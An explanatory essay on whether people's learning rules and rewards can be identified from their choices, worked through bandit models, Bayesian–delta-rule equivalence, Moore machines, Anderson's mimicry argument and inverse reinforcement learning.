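# Can a person's learning algorithm be identified from their behavior?

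## What would it mean to identify someone's learning algorithm?

A person's learning algorithm is the procedure by which experience changes what that person does. Nobody can observe it directly, so psychologists, neuroscientists and economists try to infer it from records of which option someone picked, what resulted, and what the person picked next. They usually write down a mathematical model of learning and look for the version that best fits the choices. Machine learning engineers face a similar problem when they train a system on records of what people or other programs did. Whether the procedure can be inferred for a particular person depends on how we define success.

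### A player and two slot machines

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) illustrates the method with a task that will serve as a running example. A player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays out on 20 percent of plays and the other on 80 percent, but the player doesn't initially know which is which. A payout counts as 1 and no payout as 0.

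At any given time the player has a policy, which is the probability of taking each action in each situation. With two machines and nothing else to respond to, the policy is a single number, the chance of picking the left machine. The learning rule determines how an experience changes the player's internal state, and therefore the policy. Modelers usually separate the learning rule from the choice rule. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, for instance, compares 21 models of people and artificial networks, each with a learning rule that updates the values of the options and a choice rule that converts those values into probabilities.

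A learner also needs something that makes a payout rewarding. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues distinguish primary rewards, which act through processes that evolution hard-wired, from secondary rewards, which become rewarding during a lifetime because they predict primary ones. Food is a primary reward and money is presumably a secondary one. Primary rewards probably include much more than food, water and the avoidance of pain. Singh and colleagues cite monkeys that press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and hungry rats that sometimes explore unfamiliar spaces when they could be eating. A person's innate drives are what the person finds rewarding or aversive without having learned to. Modelers represent these drives as a primary reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In the slot-machine task, the experimenter simply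 assigns 1 to a payout and assumes that the player values it the same way.

A learner consists of a starting state, a learning rule, innate drives and a way of choosing. "Learning algorithm" can mean the learning rule alone or all four together. This ambiguity causes some problems because behavior depends on all four, so a difference in one can hide a difference in another.

### Three plays by hand

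The standard model of the player has two equations. After each play, the player corrects the value Q of the machine just chosen, call it a, in light of the reward r:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

This is the delta rule, also known as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The bracket holds the gap between the reward the player received and the reward the player expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap by which the expectation moves. The player then picks machine a with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), a recipe called softmax. The inverse temperature β sets how consistently the player picks the machine with the higher learned value. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and at very high β the player almost always takes the better-looking machine. With two machines only the difference in value matters, and the chance of choosing left is

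P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(left) − Q(right))))

Suppose a player has α = 0.5 and β = 2 and starts, as in Wilson and Collins's version, with both values at 0. The chance of choosing left is then 0.5. The player picks left and wins. The gap is 1 − 0 = 1, and half of it is added to Q(left), which becomes 0.5. The chance of choosing left again is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. The player picks left again and gets nothing. The gap is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so Q(left) falls to 0.25 and the chance of choosing left falls to 0.62. On the third play, the player picks right and wins, which raises Q(right) from 0 to 0.5. The right machine now has the higher value, so the chance of choosing left on the fourth play is 0.38.

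Three plays have moved the policy from 0.50 to 0.73, then to 0.62, then to 0.38. The learning rule did not change at all.

The answer therefore matters for prediction, clinical treatment and imitation learning. Someone's current policy is a fair guide to what they will do if nothing new happens to them, but predicting how new experience would change them also requires their learning rule. Some prediction already works. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser, 2023) had people play a four-machine version of the task twice, two weeks apart, and found that parameters fitted to a person's first session predicted that person's later choices better than other people's parameters did. Clinical researchers hope to use the same kind of parameters to choose and test treatments, but a deficit is an unreliable target for treatment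 if it depends on how the model is fitted. *Prefrontal cortex stimulation normalizes deficient adaptive learning from outcome contingencies* studied volunteers with low mood instead of patients. The expected difference between them and healthy volunteers appeared when the model kept β constant throughout the task, but vanished when the researchers fitted β separately to each block. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a system trained this way and then frozen could not keep improving over months and years as humans do (continual learning), though others dispute this.

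### When is a learner identifiable?

In a given experiment, each candidate learner produces some sequences of choices more often than others, so it corresponds to a probability distribution over possible data. A set of candidate learners is identifiable when no two of them produce the same distribution. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) frames the test as whether a researcher with "infinite, exhaustive samples" could recover the quantities that generated them. The samples must be exhaustive as well as infinite, because infinite data of a narrow kind may still not be enough to tell the learners apart. Identifiability also always depends on which candidates the researcher considers.

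The simple slot-machine model does well by this standard. A player's log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of choosing left over right. They are αβ after one win on the left, and αβ(1 − α) after a win and then a failure on the left. The second value divided by the first is 1 − α, which gives α, and the first value then gives β. For the player above, the two log-odds are 1 and 0.5, so α = 0.5 and β = 2. The one exception is a player who never responds to rewards because α or β is 0. The other number then has no effect on behavior, so it can't be identified.

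Two probabilities are therefore enough in principle, but in practice a researcher meets three separate obstacles. To help explain them, the table compares the original player with a slow learner and a forgetful learner. All three experience the same events in the same order: a win on the left, a failure on the left, and a win on the right. The slow learner corrects less after each play than the original player and chooses more consistently. The forgetful learner has the original player's α and β, but the value of the unplayed machine also decays toward zero by the fraction α on every play. This forgetting rule is the basic model in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025).

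| Chance of choosing left | Original player (α = 0.5, β = 2) | Slow learner (α = 0.25, β = 4) | Forgetful learner (α = 0.5, β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First play | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second play | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Third play | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Fourth play | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

Two learners are behaviorally equivalent on a set of histories if they give the same action probabilities on every history in the set, and no amount of data from those histories can distinguish them. Suppose a payout is worth 2 to a player instead of the 1 the experimenter assigned. Every learned value doubles. If the player's β is also half as large, each product βQ stays the same, and so does every choice probability after every possible sequence of wins and failures. Behavior in this task therefore cannot reveal which of these two players wants the money more and chooses more carelessly. This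 ambiguity shows in how researchers describe β. Wilson and Collins treat it as controlling the randomness of choice, *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* calls it "value sensitivity", and Zhu and colleagues move it into the learning equation, where it becomes sensitivity to reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behavior, faces a wider ambiguity of this type. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), different rewards can produce data that no estimator could tell apart.

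Having too little data is a different problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes identification, which concerns whether the assumptions and the distribution of the data determine the answer, from estimation, which has to work with a finite sample. The original player and the slow learner are not equivalent, since their chances of choosing left on the third play are 0.62 and 0.68. But the researcher sees only one choice, not the probability behind it. If the player picks the right-hand machine on that play, the observation favors the original player over the slow learner by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. Even if an experimenter could return the player to that same third play repeatedly, with memory wiped each time, it would take roughly 400 repetitions before the evidence could be expected to reach 20 to 1. A quantity is practically identifiable only when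 the data someone can collect are enough to estimate it with useful precision.

The problem gets worse as the set of candidate rules grows. Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, used a neural network to infer the learning rule of mice without assuming a fixed equation. Repeated runs on the same data predicted the mice's choices about equally well but produced somewhat different rules, which shared their main features.

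Misspecification occurs when the true process is not among the models the researcher is fitting. A researcher who fits the plain delta rule to the forgetful learner will still get values of α and β, and more data will make those values more precise, but they won't describe the learner. Wilson and Collins recommend a check called parameter recovery, in which the researcher simulates data with known parameter values and sees whether fitting returns them. In a companion check, model recovery, the researcher simulates data from a known model and sees whether model comparison selects it. Both checks are worth doing, but neither protects against misspecification, because the simulated data come from one of the researcher's own models. Wilson and Collins therefore call successful parameter recovery a best case, and expect the mind to be far more complex than any available model.

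The choice of learning rule can greatly change the conclusions drawn from the same behavior. In *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues split the trial-to-trial changes in the policies of 13 mice into noise and a part that a learning rule could account for. A standard rule from machine learning accounted for 30 percent of the change on average. After the researchers gave the rule separate learning rates and an adjustable baseline, it accounted for 92 percent. Misspecification is the most worrying obstacle for anyone who wants to predict behavior under new conditions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that a misspecified reward model can also invalidate conclusions about unobserved situations.

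### One life, one history

In one sense, behavior contains everything we could want to know about a person's learning algorithm. A person's history is everything they have experienced and done up to a given time. Their history-conditioned policy maps every possible history to the probabilities of their next action. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines an algorithm as such a policy, where the history is long enough for learning to have happened.

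A player's full history-conditioned policy contains their learning algorithm, up to behavioral equivalence. The policy maps every possible history to the probability of each choice, such as the chance of choosing left after a win, after a win and a failure, or after 50 failures in a row. A learning algorithm determines how the player responds to experience, and the policy specifies that response for every possible history. Two learners with the same full policy are behaviorally equivalent, so no experiment on behavior alone could tell them apart.

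A snapshot of the policy contains far less information. If a researcher learns only that the player now picks left with probability 0.73, the player could be any of the three in the table, any delta-rule learner with αβ = 1 after a single win on the left, or a person who never learns and just prefers the left. A record of how the policy changes begins to separate these possibilities. After the failure on the second play, the person with the fixed preference stays at 0.73, while the others drop.

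Laskin and colleagues tested the same contrast on artificial learners. They trained one sequence-predicting network on records of a program learning to play ten slot machines, and another on records of expert play only. On new machines, the network trained on learning histories improved by trial and error, while the one trained on expert play did poorly, even when the payouts followed the same pattern as in training. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) explains that to predict the next action correctly in a record of learning, a model has to approximate the procedure that was improving the policy.

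A person's behavior shows very little of the map from histories to choices. Each play of the two machines can go four ways, left or right with a win or a failure. There are 64 possible histories after three plays, more than a million after ten, and about 10 to the power of 60 after a hundred. Over a hundred plays, a player goes through only one history of each length and makes a single choice at each. Wilson and Collins note that each trial in a learning task depends on all the earlier ones and is therefore unique, so researchers cannot simply average over repetitions.

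Researchers fill in the rest by assuming a model. Once they assume the delta rule and softmax, two numbers determine the choice probabilities on every one of those histories, including those the player never experienced. The data may provide little evidence for that model over another. The original player and the forgetful learner match on the first three plays in the table and first differ on the fourth, after the player has left a machine with some value and won on the other. If the player had stayed with the left machine, the right machine's value would have remained at zero under both rules, and the two learners would have matched for the whole session.

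Recording such a player for longer would also not help if nothing in the player's surroundings forces a change, because the record would still give little evidence of how the player would respond to one. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for networks that learn from learning histories. A network trained on histories from a stable environment may learn to keep relying on behavior that was once rewarded, while one trained on histories that include shifts in task or reward may learn to adapt to them.

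Laskin and colleagues could get around this because they could start their program afresh on as many tasks as they liked, which nobody can do with a person. Liu and colleagues approximated this by pooling many mice, in effect treating different animals as repeated runs of one learner, but they acknowledge that pooling can obscure differences between individuals. Testing the same person twice avoids pooling, but the person no longer starts fresh in the second session. When Mkrtchian and colleagues fitted the two sessions of their study separately, sensitivity to reward was higher in the second, but the change disappeared when they fitted both sessions under shared assumptions about the group. It is hard to tell from these results whether two weeks and one session of practice had changed the players.

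## Can two different learners behave identically in every situation?

Yes. For example, a player who values payouts twice as much as another but chooses half as consistently will behave identically. There are infinitely many such cases, and a few lines of algebra prove them all.

### Caring more and choosing more carelessly

Let γ be what a payout is worth to the player. The delta rule becomes

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(γr − Q(a))

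Take a second player with the same α, for whom a payout is worth cγ and whose inverse temperature is β/c, where c is any positive number. Both players start with values of zero, so the second player's values are c times the first player's at the outset, since c × 0 = 0. If that relation holds before some play, it also holds after it, because the second player's new value is

cQ(a) + α(cγr − cQ(a)) = c[Q(a) + α(γr − Q(a))]

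The relation therefore always holds. Softmax multiplies each value by the inverse temperature, so one player's product, (β/c) × cQ(a), equals the other's, βQ(a). This gives the two players the same choice probabilities after every possible sequence of wins and failures.

For example, a player with α = 0.5, β = 0.5 and a payout worth 4 matches the original player. This player's Q(left) is 2 after a win on the left, then falls to 1 after a failure. Multiplying these values by β gives 1 and 0.5, the same as for the original player.

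Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, point out that researchers can estimate β only because they tacitly assume that the reward a person feels equals the number on the screen. The learning rate doesn't depend on this assumption, though it can trade off against β when data are scarce. Van Maanen and Miletić describe behavior as fixing the ratio β/γ, but the algebra above gives the product βγ, since a player who values payouts twice as much needs half the β to make the same choices.

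A researcher who finds that some trait is correlated with β has therefore found only that it is correlated with βγ. Van Maanen and Miletić use a simulation of a different task to show how misleading this can be. They simulated 20 participants, each trying to detect a signal in noise over 200 trials, and built in a factor that tracked how much evidence each participant demanded before reporting a signal. Fitting the model for this task also requires fixing one quantity by convention. When they set the spread of the noise to 1, as is usual, the factor correlated strongly with the demand for evidence, as it should. When they set the strength of the signal to 1 instead, using the same data, the factor correlated most strongly with the spread of the noise.

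Whether a researcher can separate β from γ also depends on what they assume about the players' starting values. Suppose two players with α = 0.5 both begin by expecting 0.5 from each machine. After a win on the left, a player with γ = 1 and β = 2 chooses left with probability 0.62, and a player with γ = 2 and β = 1 does so with probability 0.68. The researcher can tell these players apart if they assume that both started at 0.5. But if the second player begins by expecting 1 from each machine, the two match again, and the researcher can't directly observe which starting value is right.

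The trade also works only if c multiplies everything the player cares about. If only money doubled in value to the player, they would give up more food for it, and their choices between the two would reveal the change. Behavior can show how much a person values one thing relative to another without revealing the overall scale.

### A Bayesian who follows the delta rule

The second exact equivalence concerns the learning rule itself. A Bayesian learner starts with degrees of belief about how often a machine pays out and revises them by the laws of probability. A convenient starting belief is the Beta(a, b) distribution, in which a and b work like counts of imaginary wins and failures before the first play. Beta(1, 1) treats every payout rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n real outcomes, s of them wins, the Bayesian's average estimate of the payout rate is

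m(n) = (a + s)/(a + b + n)

One more outcome r, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a failure, changes this to

m(n+1) = (a + s + r)/(a + b + n + 1)

The first equation says that a + s equals (a + b + n) × m(n). Substituting this into the second and rearranging gives

m(n+1) = m(n) + [1/(a + b + n + 1)] × (r − m(n))

This is the delta rule, with a starting value of a/(a + b) and a learning rate that falls as outcomes accumulate. With Beta(1, 1), the rate is 1/3 for the first outcome, 1/4 for the second and 1/5 for the third. With two machines, each learner keeps a separate estimate and count for each machine. If both learners apply the same choice rule to their estimates, they choose alike after every sequence of plays and payouts. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues prove this equivalence for one version of the two-machine task in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026).

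The table shows how the estimate of the left machine changes for this Bayesian, for the delta-rule learner with the matching falling rate, and for an ordinary delta-rule learner who starts at 0.5 and always uses a rate of 1/3.

| Event on the left machine | Bayesian, Beta(1, 1) | Delta rule, falling rate | Delta rule, fixed rate of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any play | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
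| Win | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Failure | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Win | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Announcement that the casino has replaced the machine | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Failure | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The fixed-rate learner's estimate first differs from the other two after the second win. Changing the order of outcomes also gives a clear test. The Bayesian learner's estimate is 0.5 after one win and one failure in either order, because it depends only on the totals. The fixed-rate learner's estimate depends on the order, because it gives more weight to the most recent outcome.

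The same rewriting also works for outcomes other than wins and failures. *The effect of prediction error on episodic memory encoding* rewrites a Bayesian model of several categories as a delta rule whose rate on trial t is 1/t. For rewards that vary continuously, *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* gives a Bayesian learner a rate equal to its remaining uncertainty about the average reward, divided by the sum of that uncertainty and the variance of the rewards, so the rate falls as the uncertainty does. The study compares this learner with a delta rule that has a constant rate, and behavior can distinguish the two. If the delta rule had been free to adopt the same falling rate, the two would have behaved identically.

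### When someone changes the machine

The Bayesian and the falling-rate learner match on every history made up only of plays and payouts, but they can differ when they receive other information. In the sixth row of the table, someone tells both of them that the casino has replaced the left machine. The Bayesian treated the earlier outcomes as evidence about the old machine, so its estimate returns to 0.5 and its next learning rate to 1/3. If the other learner's rate simply shrinks with each play, the announcement changes neither its estimate nor its rate. After one failure, the Bayesian's estimate is 0.33 and the other learner's is 0.57.

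The two learners need not differ in this way. A delta-rule learner could reset both its estimate and its learning rate on hearing the news, and a Bayesian learner might not believe it. The equations above cover only plays and payouts, so a researcher has to add a rule for how the learner responds to an announcement before either model can predict anything about one.

If the casino replaces the machine without saying so, the two continue to match. This Bayesian assumes that the payout rate never changes, and so can't suspect that it has. A more worldly Bayesian can. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses an approximately Bayesian model with a learning rate of

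α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

where Ω is the probability, given the latest outcome, that the world has just changed, and τ is the learner's relative uncertainty. With τ = 0.1, an outcome that suggests no change moves the estimate by a tenth of the gap. An outcome that makes a change 90 percent likely moves it by 0.91 of the gap, which all but discards the past. Earlier work had found that this model captures key aspects of how people perform on a prediction task.

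That model is also a delta rule. We may therefore be unable to tell from behavior whether someone is a Bayesian or a delta-rule learner, but we can tell whether their learning rate falls with experience and jumps after a surprise.

Rival models can fit the data already collected equally well either because no history of choices could separate them or because the histories that would separate them have not been observed. No history could show, for example, how a player's βγ divides into β and γ, so a researcher who divides it wrongly will still predict every choice correctly. A researcher who is wrong about how the player treats announcements will predict well only until the first announcement. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by algebra or by an experiment that produces a new sort of history.

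### What unlimited behavior can recover

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked a general version of this question about machines. He imagined a box with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the box from one state to another, and each state produces an output. An experimenter can choose the inputs and record the outputs but can't open the box.

Suppose a player of two slot machines repeats a choice after a win and switches after a failure. This player needs only two states, one for choosing left and one for choosing right. A second player follows the same rule but also registers whether the last play was a win, which gives four states: left after a win, left after a failure, right after a win and right after a failure. Both "left" states produce the same choice, and from either one a win leads to "left after a win" and a failure leads to "right after a failure". The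 two states therefore lead to the same choices under any future sequence of outcomes, so they can be merged without changing the player's behavior. Merging the two "right" states as well turns the four-state player into the two-state one.

If we keep merging interchangeable states until none are left, we get a minimal machine. *Moore machines duality* (Peyrière, 2021) gives a short algorithm for finding it and an elementary proof that it is unique up to isomorphism, meaning that any two minimal machines with the same behavior differ only in the names of their states. For the closely related machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, two input sequences lead to the same state of the minimal machine exactly when every possible continuation would give the same result after either one. The minimal machine therefore stores exactly the information about past inputs that its future behavior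 depends on.

People don't behave deterministically, but the merging argument still works if we replace each output with the probabilities of the next action. The number of states may then be infinite. For the delta-rule player who starts from zero, the minimal state is the pair of products βQ(left) and βQ(right). Together with α and βγ, these determine every later choice probability, so γ doesn't appear on its own in the minimal description. The Bayesian and the falling-rate learner also reduce to the same minimal machine when the inputs are only wins and failures, but they may not if announcements count as inputs too.

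Behavior can therefore reveal a good deal in principle. But Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in another. For example, a machine could imitate the two-state player for 100 plays and do something else on the 101st. The result holds even if the experimenter has several identical copies of the machine. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) concludes that observation can't establish that a model of a system is complete, but that this doesn't threaten the ordinary methods of science.

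Moore also showed that a long enough experiment will identify the minimal machine if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states and can drive the machine from any state to any other. Neither condition fits a person well, since nobody knows how many states a person has and people can't return to an earlier state.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

Psychologists reached a similar result while arguing about mental images. In the 1970s, some held that a person who pictures a letter has a spatial array in the head, something like a picture. Others held that the person has a set of abstract statements about the letter's parts and angles. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavior could not distinguish the two views, because any test of a representation also tests the processes that operate on it, and a change in the processes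 can make up for a change in the representation.

The proof divides a theory of the mind into three operations. Encoding E turns a stimulus into an internal state, transformation T turns one internal state into another, and decoding D turns an internal state into a response. Suppose a function f pairs each state of the first theory with exactly one state of a second theory, and a computable inverse, f⁻¹, leads back. The second theory can then copy the first by using

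E* = f·E, T* = f·T·f⁻¹, D* = D·f⁻¹

where the operation on the right acts first. To transform a state, the copy translates it into the first theory's terms, transforms it there and translates it back. The translations cancel between steps, so the responses are the same. The copy goes through matching steps in the same order, so it can also reproduce reaction times, provided that each of its steps takes as long as the original. Anderson admits that this may require the copy to do its translating very fast, but expects a simpler version of T* to exist in most real cases.

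For example, in an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. One theory is that they hold an image of the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turn it upright in small steps, and compare it with a stored letter. Another is that they hold statements describing the letter's lines, including their angle to the letter's axis, and change that angle in small steps. Under both theories, the judgment takes longer for letters with more tilt.

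The two learners in the table are another example of the construction. The Bayesian stores two counts, A for wins and B for failures, including the imaginary ones. The falling-rate learner stores an estimate, A/(A + B), and a total, A + B. Multiplying the estimate by the total gives A, and subtracting A from the total gives B, so each pair determines the other. *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* contrasts full Bayesian models, which represent a belief as a whole distribution, with delta-rule versions that keep a single best guess. Here, the best guess and the total are enough to rebuild the distribution.

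Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson's theorem does not support the conclusion. Hayes-Roth alleges five fallacies. Two are the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and the idea that a theory of statements deserves as much credit as an image theory once it is shown to be able to account for the same data. On this view, differences in representation can cause qualitative differences in performance.

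The objection about invertibility is serious. Suppose a learner stores an estimate but no count. One win and one failure bring the Bayesian to 0.5, and so do ten wins and ten failures, but the next win raises the estimate to 0.6 in the first case and only 0.52 in the second. A learner that remembers only the number 0.5 would have to react the same way in both cases. No invertible function connects the two learners, and an experiment can easily tell them apart. Anderson's paper allows for this, since the theorem covers only representations that preserve the same distinctions. Behavior can reveal which differences between histories a person's mind retains, but not the form in which it retains them.

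The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn also criticized the argument, and Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, if two programs have identical inputs and outputs, evidence can favor one only by bearing indirectly on the states in between. Pylyshyn thought the main evidence of this kind was how complex the processing for different tasks is, relative to each other. Anderson had already accepted that considerations other than fit to the data might help. Parsimony favored a single code for words and pictures, since one set of laws would then cover both. Efficiency favored separate codes, because programming languages had acquired separate structures for lists, arrays and strings to avoid running much more slowly. Decisive physiological data could settle the matter,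 but Anderson thought it unlikely that anyone would obtain them.

Anderson still thought modeling was worthwhile. Many theories do make different predictions, and a result that refutes one theory also refutes all of its equivalents. In 1978 no theory came close to accounting for the known results on imagery, and Anderson thought it was a better use of time to find one that did than to choose between pictures and statements. That still seems right for anyone who only wants to predict what a person will do.

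### What a person wants and how they are faring

Two players can behave identically for life even if a win means four times as much to one as to the other. This difference can matter when we study learning for reasons other than prediction. If we could give a single payout to only one of them, we might want to know who would get more out of it, and we couldn't learn that from their choices.

Clinicians face this problem with anhedonia, a reduced interest or pleasure in things that people normally enjoy. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, noted that tasks had failed to separate two possible faults in depression, a weaker response to rewards themselves and a weaker response to the prediction errors that drive learning. They tried to separate the two by fitting learning models to six datasets with 392 experimental sessions. This is reasonable,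 because the learning rate, α, affects choices differently from βγ, which combines reward sensitivity with choice consistency. However, a weak response to reward is still confounded with careless choice. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* explains that even apparent carelessness is ambiguous, because a person whose choices vary a lot may be exploring on purpose or may have failed to learn.

Two studies did not find lower fitted sensitivity to reward in people who enjoy things less, as we would expect to see if it measured enjoyment. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* reports an average sensitivity of 5.89 in an anhedonic group and 5.53 in a comparison group, and the statistics favored no difference by about 5 to 1. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* found that, among people with depression,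 those with more anhedonia had slower learning and higher fitted sensitivity to outcomes. The association disappeared when the researchers included participants without depression. The fitted values are consistent with two explanations. People with anhedonia may enjoy rewards less but also choose more consistently, or anhedonia may have little to do with how people play a short game for points.

The hidden scale matters much less for working out what a person wants. Multiplying every reward by the same factor doesn't change the person's priorities, so a helper could still choose what the person would choose. Other changes to the rewards, such as potential shaping, can also leave settled behavior unchanged, and those need separate treatment. The scale matters more when we compare two people, or the same person before and after an illness. A drop in βγ could mean that life has become less rewarding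 or that the person has become more erratic, and only the first is clearly a loss of enjoyment.

Two learners may still differ even if the difference could never affect a choice. The four-state player registers whether the last play was a win, which never affects its choices, but in a person that extra state might be the pleasure of winning. Behavior is also only one source of evidence, as Anderson's remarks on physiology imply. We could ask the players how much they enjoyed a win. Their answers are behavior too, so two players who answer differently are no longer equivalent once the set of histories includes the question. But an answer depends on how the person converts a feeling into words or numbers as well as on the feeling, so two players who both rate a win at 8 out of 10 could still differ in how much they enjoyed it.

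## How much does settled behavior reveal about a person's drives?

Settled behavior can't fully determine a person's rewards, meaning everything they currently find rewarding, whether innate or acquired. Suppose someone has stopped learning, so their policy no longer changes, and we know that policy exactly. If we also know exactly how they turn rewards into choices, we can rule out some rewards, but many will still fit, and these will differ in more than overall scale. If we don't know how they turn rewards into choices, any reward will fit.

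### Rewards that explain anything

Inverse reinforcement learning usually describes a person's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. (In the slot-machine equations γ stood for the worth of a payout, but from here on it is the discount factor.) A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as the same reward now. The researcher observes the person's policy and looks for the reward function R that produced it.

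Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its first formal treatment in 2000. They assumed that the person always takes the best available action, and worked out which rewards would make the observed policy the best one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* why many different rewards pass this test. If every outcome is worth the same, every policy is a best policy, so complete indifference is consistent with any behavior. A researcher can also make any behavior rational by assigning a positive reward to whatever the person does in each state and zero to everything else. Ng and Russell chose, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives most clearly. This convention gives a definite answer, but the behavior itself is not evidence for that answer over the other rewards that fit.

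Potential shaping is a less obvious ambiguity. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward for going from s to the next state s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the person's reward for arriving in a state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) on the following step. Because the subtraction comes one step later, it is discounted by γ and exactly cancels the addition. Over a whole life, only −Φ of the starting state remains. That term is the same whatever the person does, so it can't affect any choice. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment with the same discount factor.

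### The gym lover and the gym hater

People don't always take the best action, and we might be able to infer from how often they miss it how much better it is. If someone picks the better option 99 percent of the time, it is presumably better by a wide margin. Cao and colleagues therefore study a person who maximizes reward plus a bonus for varying their choices, which is called entropy regularization. The resulting policy is a softmax, as in the slot-machine model, except that Q(s, a) now includes the discounted value of everything that follows the action.

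The extra information doesn't remove the ambiguity. Let v(s) be the long-run value to the person of being in state s, including the bonus. The softmax policy satisfies log π(a|s) = β(Q(s, a) − v(s)), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, so Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]. Combining the two gives

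R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Cao and colleagues prove that for any values v, there is exactly one reward function that would lead a person to follow the observed policy and have those values.

For example, suppose a person moves around a circuit from home to the gym to a café and back home. In each place they can stay or move to the next one. They leave home with probability 0.8, and the gym and the café with probability 0.5 each. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.5. The table gives three rewards that all produce this policy, with v(home) and v(café) set to 0 in each.

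| Action | Indifferent, v(gym) = 0 | Gym lover, v(gym) = 2 | Gym hater, v(gym) = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Leave home | −0.22 | −1.22 | 0.78 |
| Stay at the gym | −0.69 | 0.31 | −1.69 |
| Leave the gym | −0.69 | 1.31 | −2.69 |
| Stay at the café | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Leave the café | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The gym lover finds leaving home a chore but enjoys the gym. For them, leaving is worth −1.22 now plus half of the gym's value of 2, which makes −0.22. The gym hater likes getting out of the house but dislikes the gym, so leaving is worth 0.78 now minus 1 for the gym, which is also −0.22. Staying at home is worth −1.61 to both, so both leave with probability 0.8. They go to the gym equally often and stay equally long, even though only one of them enjoys being there.

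This happens because the circuit has six rewards, one for each action in each place, but the policy gives only three independent probabilities. That leaves three numbers undetermined, one for each place. With n states, the policy always leaves n numbers undetermined, however many actions there are. One of them doesn't matter, because adding the same constant to every reward never changes a choice.

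Cao and colleagues note that many existing methods in effect treat v as constant, which assumes that the person considers only the next reward. This assumption gives the first column of the table, and more data doesn't make it more accurate. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides guarantees on how accurately a finite sample can recover one representative reward, which a least-squares rule selects. The guarantees apply to that representative, but the person's own reward could be any of the other rewards it represents.

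### A change of route

The three rewards lead to different behavior once circumstances change. Suppose the person stops caring about the future (γ = 0). The indifferent person still leaves home with probability 0.80. The gym lover's probability falls to 0.60, because the trip is a chore and the later pleasure of the gym no longer counts. The gym hater's probability rises to 0.92.

Observing the same person under two discount factors, or in two environments, can therefore remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition. Let w and w̃ be functions that assign a number to each state, and let a tilde mark the second situation. The two situations are different enough if the equation

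w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of w and w̃ is constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Each situation on its own leaves some shaping of the reward undetermined, and the ambiguity survives only if the same change to the reward counts as shaping in both.

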